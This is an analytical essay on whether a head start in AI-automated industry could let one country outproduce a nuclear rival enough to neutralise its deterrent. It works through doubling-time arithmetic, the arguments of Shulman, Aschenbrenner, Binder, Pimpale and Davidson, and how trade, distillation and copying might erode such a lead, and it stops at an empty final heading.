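# Lead times and growth rates in claims of a decisive production advantage over nuclear rivals

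## What a lead in automated production is and how it compounds

Some writers on AI argue that the first country to automate its industry could outproduce its rivals by so much that their nuclear weapons would no longer protect them. Others expect the rivals to copy the technology before the gap grows that wide, and some think a nuclear state can keep its deterrent working without matching the leader's output. Much of the disagreement depends on a few quantities, which a simple case illustrates. Country A automates its mines, power stations and factories some months or years before country B, which has nuclear weapons. How much more can A build than B, and is that enough to make B's weapons useless?

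B's safety rests on its *second-strike capability*, its ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of its own. As Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, attacking B is suicidal as long as enough of B's weapons would survive to do unacceptable damage. Merely outnumbering B's arsenal therefore does A little good. A has to limit the damage from B's retaliation to something A's own leaders would accept, and it has to be confident of this in advance, without a full test.

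A country that managed this might be moving toward a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for complete world domination. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) adopts his definition and considers whether a country could gain such an advantage by economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. The paper is from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

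This growth depends on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) defines as AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that AGI could also do physical work, because an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot. Robot labour would be cheap too, since a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour saves its purchase price in wages in about six weeks.

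An *industrial explosion* is the rapid, compounding growth of physical output that becomes possible once machines can build more machines without human labour. At present, a country gains little by building factories faster than it can find people to staff them. The United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of its investment replaces worn-out equipment. Once factories can make the machines that staff them, a shortage of workers no longer limits growth, and a country can reinvest most of its output in new capacity. Binder estimates that output could then double roughly every year.

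### The arithmetic of a head start

Suppose A and B start at the same size, and each doubles its output every T years once it has automated. A starts L years before B. Call the output of either country before automation 1, and count time t from A's start. A then produces 2^(t/T), and B, once it has started, produces 2^((t − L)/T). Dividing A's output by B's gives the production ratio:

production ratio = 2^(L/T)

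The formula no longer contains the time t. The ratio rises while A grows alone, reaches 2^(L/T) on the day B starts, and stays there as long as both grow at the same rate. The absolute gap keeps widening, though. At a ratio of four, A is three units ahead when B makes one unit and six ahead when B makes two. The ratio also depends on starting size, so if A begins at half B's size, every ratio the formula gives must be halved.

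In Binder's example, A has a two-year head start and output doubles every year, so A produces four times as much as B. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The table uses these gaps as hypothetical leads in automated industry, although they measure only how far apart the AI models are.

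| Lead (L) | Output doubles every 2 years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 128 |
| 14 months | 1.5 | 2.2 | 16,384 |
| 2 years | 2 | 4 | about 17 million |

With yearly doubling, a seven-month lead means A produces 50% more than B, which is useful but far from domination. With monthly doubling, the same lead means A produces 128 times as much. The largest entries are only arithmetic, because growth at that pace would hit physical limits first. Monthly doubling would also come at a much later stage of technology than yearly doubling. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, and considers doublings within weeks plausible only near the limit of what technology allows.

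Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons still firmly limit what Washington can make Moscow do. With yearly doubling, A would need a lead of almost four years over an equal rival to reach a ratio of 15. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States has never put anything like its whole economic advantage into neutralizing Russia's arsenal. But it does show that a large output ratio is not enough by itself to remove the limits a nuclear rival can impose.

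Arsenals also build up over time, while the production ratio compares rates of output. If A again has a seven-month lead and doubles its output yearly, and B's output stays level until it automates, then over those seven months A makes about 0.72 of a year's worth of its original output and B makes 0.58. A's surplus when B starts automating equals about seven weeks of A's original production. After a two-year lead, the surplus is about two and a third years' worth. These figures overstate A's advantage because they count all of its output as available for weapons, and a country that puts everything into weapons stops growing. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output doubles every 20 months instead of every 12. If both countries reinvest only half, a two-year lead gives a production ratio of 2.3 instead of four.

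No country could switch straight to its fastest growth, because today's economies make too few machine tools and too little metal and would have to build up those industries first. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models this transition for the American economy, sector by sector, assuming that full automation is already possible and techniques otherwise stay the same. It uses energy production as the best single proxy for the size of the whole economy. If existing plants run their usual hours, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and reaches four times its starting level after 6.2 years.

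If A and B in Binder's example both follow this path two years apart, A has not yet doubled its energy output when B starts. About six years after A automated, A's output is four times its old level and B's is about twice, so the ratio is two. The ratio eventually settles a little under three, because the model's long-run doubling time is about 1.3 years. The formula 2^(L/T) therefore overstates an early lead. Running all plant around the clock shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, not counting construction delays. Machinery and primary metals double within months, so A could pull ahead sooner in goods that depend mainly on them, though its own expansion would compete for the same machines.

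The formula can also err in the other direction. It assumes steady exponential growth, under which two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. Forethought argues that growth after AGI may instead be *superexponential*, meaning that the growth rate rises as output rises. The piece illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k here is a constant that sets the pace. A country that starts larger then also grows faster. If A starts at twice B's size, it is three times B's size by the time its own output has doubled, and 11 times B's size by the time its output has grown tenfold. Under this kind of growth, an early lead matters far more than the table suggests, provided that B cannot share in A's growth through trade or copying.

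### Leads in AI, in industry and in arms

Epoch AI's seven-month figure measures the gap between AI models. A newer estimate, from Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, is up to nine months. Neither figure measures how far apart the two countries would be in automating their factories or in fielding what those factories make.

For industry, L is the time from the start of one country's automated growth to the start of its rival's. The start dates depend on robots, machine tools, electricity and permission to build, and the country with the best AI models may not have the most of these. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), a report on Stanford's yearly AI Index, puts the United States ahead in the number of leading models and in private investment, and China ahead in robots. In Forethought's podcast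 episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. If that happened, L would be negative for the country that led in AI. If output doubled every year and that country automated a year after its rival, it would have half the rival's output.

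A military lead takes longer still, because somebody has to build the weapons, test them and learn to use them. The United States is ahead in AI models, but *Out of Ammo*, a Council on Foreign Relations report by Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026), finds that it has neither enough weapons to counter China's growing arsenal nor the industrial capacity to produce them at scale. Winter-Levy adds that armed forces rarely absorb a technology as fast as it advances, since testing, doctrine and bureaucracy all take time. Large defensive systems are also slow to build. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites the Trump administration's estimate of three years for Golden Dome, its planned missile defence, and considers even that optimistic. Automated construction might shorten this, but at anything like today's pace, a seven-month lead would be over long before the system was finished.

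The best-known argument for a decisive lead treats all of these together. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts) could be militarily decisive even against a nuclear deterrent, and that "mere months" might suffice. He relies partly on what such an AI could invent and partly on robot factories building thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. The invention argument might work with a short lead, if inventions come fast enough and need little building. The factory argument needs an industrial lead, and Aschenbrenner allows up to a decade for the leader's economy to pull far ahead. He expects economic growth in the tens of percent a year. At 30 percent, a three-year lead over an otherwise equal rival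 would give the leader only 2.2 times the rival's output. He also doesn't assume that the United States would have the industrial lead, since he thinks China is better at building things and points out that in a decade it added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

### The quantities in dispute

The doubling time determines how much each month of lead multiplies the production ratio, and doubling the length of the lead squares that ratio. If the rival can catch up only by copying, the lead L can be no longer than the *diffusion lag*, the time between one country's first use of a technology and another's effective use of it. Binder calls a few years of diffusion a rounding error, which is fair for his question of whether an industrial explosion will happen at all, but between two rivals a few years may be the entire lead. Forethought finds copying the most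 convincing objection to its own argument, and thinks the leader could outgrow the world only by making a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

The *cost-exchange ratio*, k, is the amount the leader must spend to cancel each dollar the rival spends on keeping its deterrent, so it determines how much extra output A needs. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, which makes k ten. If A and B put the same share of their output into this contest, a fourfold production advantage is not enough when k is ten, but would be ample if k were two. The *required lead* is the shortest lead at which A's extra output covers k. Pimpale also imagines AI cutting the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million. That would bring k down to 0.1, and A could win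 the exchange without outproducing B. If interceptors become cheap because robots make them in vast numbers, the production ratio already includes that gain, and lowering k as well would count it twice. Only savings from better design or cheaper research should lower k.

B's response time matters because A's advantage counts only if A can use it before B adapts. Winter-Levy describes a race between how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast the threatened state adjusts. He thinks an industrial build-up gives B more warning than a breakthrough in intelligence analysis would, because a rival can see new factories and defensive systems. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a deterrent mainly gives its owner time to make its forces harder to eliminate, and that a state without a comparable AI base could not do this fast enough.

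## The case that a production lead would overwhelm a nuclear rival

Country A could use a production lead to defeat a nuclear rival, country B, in two ways. It could turn its extra output into so many weapons and defenses that B could no longer retaliate effectively. Or it could leave B alone and keep growing until B made up only a tiny share of the world economy. Writers who expect a decisive lead often move between the military argument and the economic one, because the same growth would drive both. But the two routes have different requirements, and the economic one would leave B with its nuclear weapons.

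### Outbuilding the rival's deterrent

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, gave an early version of the military argument in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a major power that missed an AI-driven industrial expansion would be "helpless" against one that had gone through it. He was explaining why governments that distrust one another might approve vast robot industries despite the danger of losing control of them. A country one or two years ahead, he said, could delay building robot armies because its lead would leave it some time. This implies that such a lead is valuable, but not that it would be enough to disarm a rival.

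He went further in 2024, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He imagined a country whose stock of military equipment had grown by several orders of magnitude facing another that was "maybe one or two years behind technologically." He thought it might be no contest, meaning that the leader could disable its rival's forces without significant casualties on either side, not just come out of a nuclear war in better shape. This was partly because the leader might have thousands or tens of thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

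This conclusion depends on how fast Shulman expects industry to grow. In the first part of his 2023 interview with Patel, he based his estimate on the cost of machines. A company today might spread the cost of a factory over ten years. If all of industry is to double in one year, the factory has to pay for itself in about that time, which makes capital roughly ten times as expensive. Shulman expects savings to offset this because AI would replace paid workers, improve designs and build on a far larger scale. The number of robots would then double in less than a year, and later within months. Binder uses American industrial data, assumes today's production methods, and estimates a doubling time of about a year.

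If output doubles every two months, a one-year lead over an equal rival gives a production ratio of 64, and a two-year lead gives 4,096. If output doubles every year, the same leads give ratios of two and four. The pace is partly a choice. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that even people who favour fast growth might settle for a doubling every year instead of every month, to leave time for managing the dangers. But the great powers would have to agree to the slower pace, and he thinks the fear of falling behind militarily is the strongest pressure against it.

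80,000 Hours' summary of the episode describes rivals growing to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times the size of a country that delays. Those figures fit a country that stays out altogether. If A doubles every year and B doesn't grow, A becomes ten times B's size after 3.3 years, 100 times after 6.6 and 1,000 times after ten. If B joins in after two years and then grows as fast as A, the ratio stays at four. A therefore reaches 1,000 times B's size only if B stays out for ten doublings of A's economy, however long those take.

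Ten doublings would also use up most of the room for growth on Earth. By Shulman's figures, capturing 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight that reaches the planet would supply 1,000 to 2,000 times the energy people use now, or ten to eleven doublings.

Aschenbrenner's argument in Situational Awareness relies less on production volume than on how outdated the rival's technology would be. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The Iraqi army was at least as large as the American-led coalition's and had had time to dig in. Yet the ground war lasted 100 hours, and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks while the coalition lost 31. Aschenbrenner then supposes that superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, each year of lead would equal more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would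 create a gap like the one in the Gulf War.

He is more confident about some leads than others. A lead of one to three years "could" be as decisive as the coalition's advantage, while "a couple years" would mean complete dominance. He suggests that months might be enough if AI improves so quickly that the leader has substantially superhuman systems while its rival's are still at roughly human level.

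However, Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition won overwhelmingly despite losing 31 tanks and 292 people, but a handful of surviving nuclear weapons could destroy whole cities. The coalition also won without outnumbering its opponent, so the war supports the part of Aschenbrenner's case that rests on invention but has little bearing on whether a country could win by building more.

Binder focuses on production but claims less for it. He expects that a country with an automated economy could make more of every type of weapon than its rivals. Robots would run its arms factories and it would need fewer and fewer soldiers, so a small country with automated industry could have far more firepower than a populous one without it. Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and notes that American war planners funded such tables to learn how fast industry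 could switch to making arms. He doesn't claim that outproducing a rival would cancel its nuclear deterrent. The fourfold advantage in his example might well decide a conventional war, in which both sides' losses add up over months, but a nuclear state needs only enough surviving weapons to do unacceptable damage once.

### Cheaper weapons and faster design

A country might also gain an advantage without a larger economy, if AI made its weapons much cheaper than its rival's. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The savings would come from engineering, testing, paperwork and management, so they would not require progress in robotics. He bases this partly on the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and overheads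 such as finance and legal work take another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to production, including technicians, production engineers, materials and components.

On their own, these accounts support a large cost reduction, but not a tenfold one. If AI did all the research and overhead work for nothing, total costs would fall by between half and a little over two-thirds. To bring them down to a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale thinks components could become much cheaper too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, which the manufacturer has to recover from a few sales. But bulk orders would lower that price even without better AI.

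The tenfold advantage also assumes that the rival's costs don't change. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer post by Pimpale, describes a scenario set between 2032 and 2038 in which the United States and China both use AI agents throughout their defense industries, and one is significantly ahead. The lagging country's costs would then fall too, but later or by less. The leading AI in this scenario does almost all routine office work and most programming, but isn't necessarily superintelligent. Part of this may come sooner than Pimpale assumes, since Binder reported in August 2026 that researchers at the frontier AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code.

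Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years from achieving "a sufficient AI lead" to become able to disarm its rival. He doesn't say how large that lead must be, though he says that a smaller one makes success harder. He puts the current American lead over China at seven months and warns that it could easily reverse. If the lead stayed at seven months, then even in a two-year build-up China would have 17 months to strengthen its defenses using AI as good as the United States had at the start.

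Pimpale gives two reasons the lead could grow instead. A country with stronger AI can use it to improve its AI faster. He also suspects that rival laboratories are nearly level today largely because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them. Governments might stop this once they treat AI as a matter of national security.

Pimpale's argument also depends on how quickly each side can redesign its forces. As B develops countermeasures, A develops answers to them, and A's better AI lets it go through this cycle faster. Pimpale admits that keeping the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than building a defense against it, so A's speed has to make up for a harder task. AI can speed up development only until experiments become the bottleneck. After that, A has to wait for test results however good its AI is, so its advantage in each cycle shrinks.

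The table compares these claims. Where a writer gives only a range for growth, the table uses one value from that range. The production ratios assume that the leader and its rival start at the same size.

| Claim | Lead | Growth | Production ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, in 80,000 Hours | 1 to 2 years | Doubling within months (here, every two) | 64 to 4,096 |
| Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness | 1 to 3 years | Tens of percent a year (here, 30%) | 1.3 to 2.2 |
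| Binder | 2 years | Doubling every year | 4 |
| Pimpale | Not fixed; build-up takes 2 to 5 years | No industrial explosion needed | None; relies on lower costs |

Shulman and Aschenbrenner give similar lead times, but their growth rates imply production ratios that differ by a factor of dozens for a one-year lead and thousands for a two-year lead. Only Shulman's growth rates would make production volume the main source of the advantage within two years. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on new inventions, and Pimpale's depends on lower costs and faster redesign.

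Whichever of these A relies on, the military argument assumes that:

- A's output rises, or its costs fall, fast enough to outweigh whatever B can spend on its deterrent.
- A stays ahead until its new forces exist in quantity and work, which takes longer than opening the first automated factories.
- A puts much of its surplus into this contest instead of into consumption or further growth.
- B cannot restore its deterrent cheaply and quickly while A builds.
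- A's leaders become confident enough of success to act on it or to make threats that B believes.

### Outgrowing the rival

Shulman remarks in the same 80,000 Hours interview that a country might have fewer moral qualms about outgrowing a rival than about disarming it. Tom Davidson developed this idea in Forethought's paper on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. The argument depends on superexponential growth. Davidson expects this after AGI because a country could then spend its output on making more labour, which would in turn produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

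His equation, Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), gives a country's output after t years. Here k is a growth constant, unrelated to the cost-exchange ratio. The economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so doubling output doubles the growth rate.

Suppose A starts with an output of 2 and B with an output of 1, and the growth constant is 0.05. A then initially grows at 10 percent a year and B at 5 percent.

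| Year | A's output | B's output | Ratio | A's growth rate | B's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 20% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 100% | 9.1% |

The ratio takes five years to rise from two to three, and only four more to reach 11. In year ten the equation gives A infinite output, which is impossible, so the equation can describe only the years before growth reaches physical limits.

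In the example, A's twofold advantage in size also gives it a ten-year lead, because both economies grow slowly at first. B reaches an output of 2, where A began, in year ten, and it reaches every later level ten years after A. If growth stopped accelerating once output was doubling every two years, the ratio of A's output to B's would settle at 2^(10/2), or 32, and A would have 97 percent of their combined output. This fits Davidson's remark that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to make up the vast majority of the world economy. However, a rival that can copy A's technology could get it in less than ten years.

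Real countries face more than one rival. If the others trade with one another, one country needs more than half of world output to outgrow them all, and the United States has about a quarter. Forethought compares US prospects with those of Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. Davidson calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. A country with 25 percent can't multiply its share by eight, but the ratio of its output to everyone else's could rise eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a share of 73 percent. The comparison shows that a leading economy can gain a great deal of ground, but not that AI would produce a gain of the same size, or how long the gain would take.

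Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. In his example, a company with a monopoly on the most advanced AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and machines, and doubles it every month for nine months, reaching $512 trillion. That is more than the roughly $400 trillion he estimates for the rest of the world. This scenario requires the rest of the world's capital to stay about level and the government not to intervene.

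Nine months is close to recent estimates of the American lead in AI models, so the extreme result comes from the doubling time. With yearly doubling, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. Davidson says he would bet against monthly doubling immediately after AGI, though he later added that it becomes more plausible if AI has first gone through rapid self-improvement.

Even a very large economic lead might not last. Davidson expects a leader to stop growing when it reaches the limits of technology, after which other countries would catch up. The leader could prevent this by using its lead to take resources that nobody yet controls, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a robotic industry doubling 12 times in a year would reach 4,096 times its original size. A rival a year behind might find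 the leader's robots already on the Moon and the asteroids, and the gap in resources could remain after both countries had the same technology. Davidson is less sure that space would widen the gap. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the new resources, which would make its lead permanent without making it larger.

For A to dominate economically, then:

- Growth has to speed up as an economy gets larger, or at least stay fast enough for an early advantage to multiply.
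- A, alone or with allies, needs more than half of world output.
- A has to keep its technology from spreading, even where selling it would be profitable.
- B and other countries must not use force, or nuclear threats, to stop A while they still can. Davidson deliberately leaves this possibility out of his analysis.
- If the advantage is to last, A has to secure new resources before the others reach them.

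### Why outgrowing a nuclear state does not disarm it

Over the nine years of the worked example, B's share of the two countries' combined output falls from a third to a twelfth, but its own output rises by 82 percent. If B keeps spending the same fraction of its output on nuclear forces, it has more money for them every year. A's growth reduces B's weight in the world economy, but B's missiles can still do as much damage as before. They lose their value only if A builds something that can stop them or destroy them before launch.

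Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AGI race will not "rule the world," though it would still gain a great deal. Nuclear threats are credible only when the stakes are high enough, which is why American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A much stronger country could therefore win proxy wars and push its rival out of distant regions. If the United States lost the race, they expect it would lose the power to police the globe but could still deter an invasion of its own territory, so the winner would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

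A could use its new wealth to pay for a military build-up. In year nine it produces 11 times as much as B. If both countries spent the same share of their output on the military, that would be just enough to cover the cost-exchange ratio of ten in Pimpale's missile example. A year earlier, A produces only six times as much, which is too little. But a build-up would succeed only if everything the military argument assumes were true, and B would have had most of a decade to anticipate it.

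*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also describes a political route, in which the leading country outgrows and outlasts its rival until the rival's political system collapses, as the Soviet Union's did after a long and costly arms race with a richer opponent. It describes Russia as vulnerable to this because Russia has almost no AI industry, and predicts that China will use its own AI to protect itself. The Soviet case is a poor precedent for disarmament, because Russia kept a nuclear arsenal that is still large enough to deter the United States.

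## The case that rivals would copy and catch up

Country A's lead would be worth most if other countries made no progress or had to repeat A's work alone. But A's rivals can trade with one another, refuse to sell A things it cannot make, and copy what it invents. Tom Davidson raises all three objections to his own thesis in Forethought's paper on whether one country could outgrow the world. He thinks A could overcome the first two, though not without some loss. He is much less sure it could overcome copying, which is also the objection that matters most for country B, A's nuclear rival.

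### Trade and the need for a majority

In Davidson's growth equation, larger economies grow faster because they have more output to reinvest. When countries trade, each can use the others' machines and inventions, so growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. Suppose every country gets advanced AI at once, and the United States, with 25 percent of world output, trades with nobody while the other countries trade among themselves. The others then start with three times the American growth rate, and the American share of world output shrinks toward zero. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output.

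Davidson doubts that the United States could bargain its way to more than half of world output. A country that would shrink without trade can't demand terms that raise its share, and a century of trade has not given the United States a majority. It could reach half with allies, since Forethought's rounded figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent, but the bloc would fall below half if Australia alone dropped out.

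A bloc with a bare majority of world output would also take a long time to pull far ahead. Under Davidson's equation, a bloc with 50.5 percent would have to grow about 50-fold before it was twice the size of everyone else combined. A country with 73 percent, the share the United States would have after a rise like Britain's in the industrial revolution, would be ten times the size of everyone else combined after growing little more than fivefold.

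A bloc that outgrew the rest would also set a precedent for its own members to do the same to each other. If 100 people each own an equal share of the economy, 51 of them can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away. The second answer is more convincing, but it applies only to a single country, and today's 50.5 percent share belongs to more than 30 countries.

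The threshold is lower if A is competing only with B. A then needs to be larger than B and the countries that keep trading with B combined, which may not include the whole world. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output and China about 20, so the countries that produce the other 55 percent could decide the outcome. If they trade freely with both, machines and inventions reach both, and neither can easily get far ahead. A would have to persuade or force them to stop trading with B, one of their largest customers.

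### What A cannot make for itself

No country makes everything its economy needs to grow. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on computer chips. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, report that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and that each EUV machine needs more than 100,000 components. If A suddenly stopped trading, it would have to build many such industries from scratch.

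Davidson thinks a fast-growing leader might accept that loss. In his example, the United States produces more than half of world output when it cuts off trade, and output everywhere falls to a third of its former level. The American share stays the same, so the country is still on course to outgrow the rest of the world. Renewed growth makes up the loss, perhaps after only "a few weeks of slower growth."

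Recovering from a threefold fall in output requires about 1.6 doublings, which take 11 days if output doubles every week and 19 months if it doubles every year. The example also assumes that the break hurts everyone equally. If A produces four times as much as B and only A loses two-thirds of its output, the ratio of A's output to B's drops to 1.3.

Forethought's paper describes two gentler options. A could reduce its trade gradually, so that its output grows more slowly but never falls. Or it could threaten to leave in order to get a deal that keeps trade going and still lets it pull ahead. Either would work best if A's essential suppliers were its allies. At present this favours the United States over China, because ASML's home country is an American ally and export restrictions make lithography one of the main obstacles to producing AI chips in China. Dependence on others might therefore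 slow A down, but it could slow B down more.

### How A's technology would reach B

Inventing something is usually harder than copying it. During the 20th century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting existing technology. Davidson expects the same to happen with AI, and points out that even an announcement can help a follower. When OpenAI introduced o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power per answer. He thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce.

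Selling AI services reveals more to rivals. In *distillation*, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers. When Anthropic released a new model, one of the companies, MiniMax, switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, gives a later total of at least 44.8 million exchanges, after Anthropic also accused operators linked to Alibaba.

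How much this has helped China is less clear. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP warns that test scores cannot separate the two explanations.

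Distillation can keep a follower close, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model does. The Chinese researchers who used o1's answers warned that relying on the method too heavily would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this limit into a model of two countries developing AI:

follower's speed = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

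The last term represents copying. The constant δ is about 0.106 a month, so copying closes roughly a tenth of the remaining gap each month. At first, a follower that starts six months behind gets 81 percent of its progress from copying. If the leader stops, the follower still needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, chose the numbers to fit a published scenario, so they illustrate how copying might work but do not measure it.

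Davidson also considers it unrealistic to stop a foreign country from getting hold of a chip, phone or robot and taking it apart to learn how it works. He thinks spying and hacking are hard to block as well. But he expects technology to spread mainly because A's own companies would want to use factories abroad.

If American companies develop AGI, they will have abundant AI labour but only a minority of the world's workers, factories and raw materials. One of these companies could earn a great deal by using its AI to show workers in Germany how to build better robots with the machines they already have. A monopoly could keep most of the profit, while competing AI companies might have to leave much of it to the German factory owners. Either way, the robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside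 the United States, even if it has a big lead in AI.

This would make it harder for the United States to outgrow the world, but it wouldn't necessarily help China. Germany is an American ally, and robots built there would add to the output of an American-led bloc. They would help China only if Germany sold them to China or failed to protect the designs. Davidson also leaves open whether American companies could buy most of the factories abroad, or instruct their AIs not to help foreign companies copy American technology. Owning the factories would give the United States income and influence, but the host government could still tax them, or seize them in a crisis.

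### Whether A could keep its secrets

The AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that rivals may not be able to keep up by copying if progress becomes much faster. He imagines progress like that of the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thinks a 30-year technological lead has often been decisive since that revolution began, so a lead of about four months to three years might be enough in the faster world. He argues that leaks and spying would speed up only a little, because they would still depend on people working at human speed in much the same institutions.

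In Gan's equation, if A advances at a constant speed and B only copies, B falls behind until its lag reaches 1/δ, or about nine months, and then keeps pace. Making A faster increases its lead in capability but not in time. If the same lag applied to industry, A would produce 1.7 times as much as an otherwise equal rival when output doubled every year, and 512 times as much when it doubled every month. The lag would shorten only if copying also sped up, raising δ.

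Kokotajlo later found a flaw in his argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) distinguishes a lead in ideas from a lead in time. Suppose A has 100 secret ideas and its rival B can discover 100 ideas a year, which puts A one year ahead. If progress everywhere becomes ten times as fast, B needs about five weeks to find them. To stay a year ahead, A would need 1,000 secret ideas. Kokotajlo concludes that a leader's advantage in time shrinks automatically as progress speeds up, unless the leader produces a large part of that progress itself and keeps it secret.

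This correction makes a large difference to the production ratio. Suppose A is a year ahead and output doubles every year, so A produces twice as much as its rival. If output instead doubles ten times a year, the ratio rises to 1,024 if A stays a year ahead, but remains at two if A's lead shrinks to a tenth of a year. Fast growth therefore doesn't make a lead decisive unless A also keeps most of the important advances to itself. Kokotajlo's review still suggests that a single company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start might be able to gain a decisive advantage.

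Some people expect secrecy to become easier once AIs do the research, because few humans would know anything worth stealing and a spy could not get hired as a researcher. Replacing human researchers would also end the job changes that Pimpale suspects keep rival laboratories nearly level. But B could still learn from A's sales, publications and foreign factories, and could use its own AIs to study whatever it bought. Copying might speed up as much as invention if B's AIs were almost as good as A's, but if they were far worse, B might not understand A's products until they were obsolete.

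History gives some reason to doubt that A could keep the technology of a whole economy secret. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans and expertise. Kokotajlo replies that an AI project is much less leaky than an economy and would need to keep its secrets for a far shorter time. His reply is reasonable for AI research but weaker for automated industry, which would put the technology in thousands of mines, factories and power stations.

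The leader could try to stop the spread by law, but Forethought's paper explains why this would be hard for the United States. An American company that sells advanced robots abroad keeps the profit, while the whole country faces a stronger rival. The government would have to forbid many profitable deals, making Americans poorer in the short run in return for a larger share of future output. Competing companies would resist, and excluding friendly democracies would conflict with American values. Davidson thinks a small group that seized power with the help of obedient AIs might have enough control to enforce such a ban.

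He considers it more likely that the United States and its allies would deny AGI to authoritarian countries by extending their controls on AI chips. AsiaOne reported in November 2026 that Washington would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Controls on AI services look weaker, since Anthropic's ban on sales to China did not prevent millions of exchanges. A could withhold its best models from every customer, but it would give up the income that pays for much of its growth.

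### Blueprints and factories

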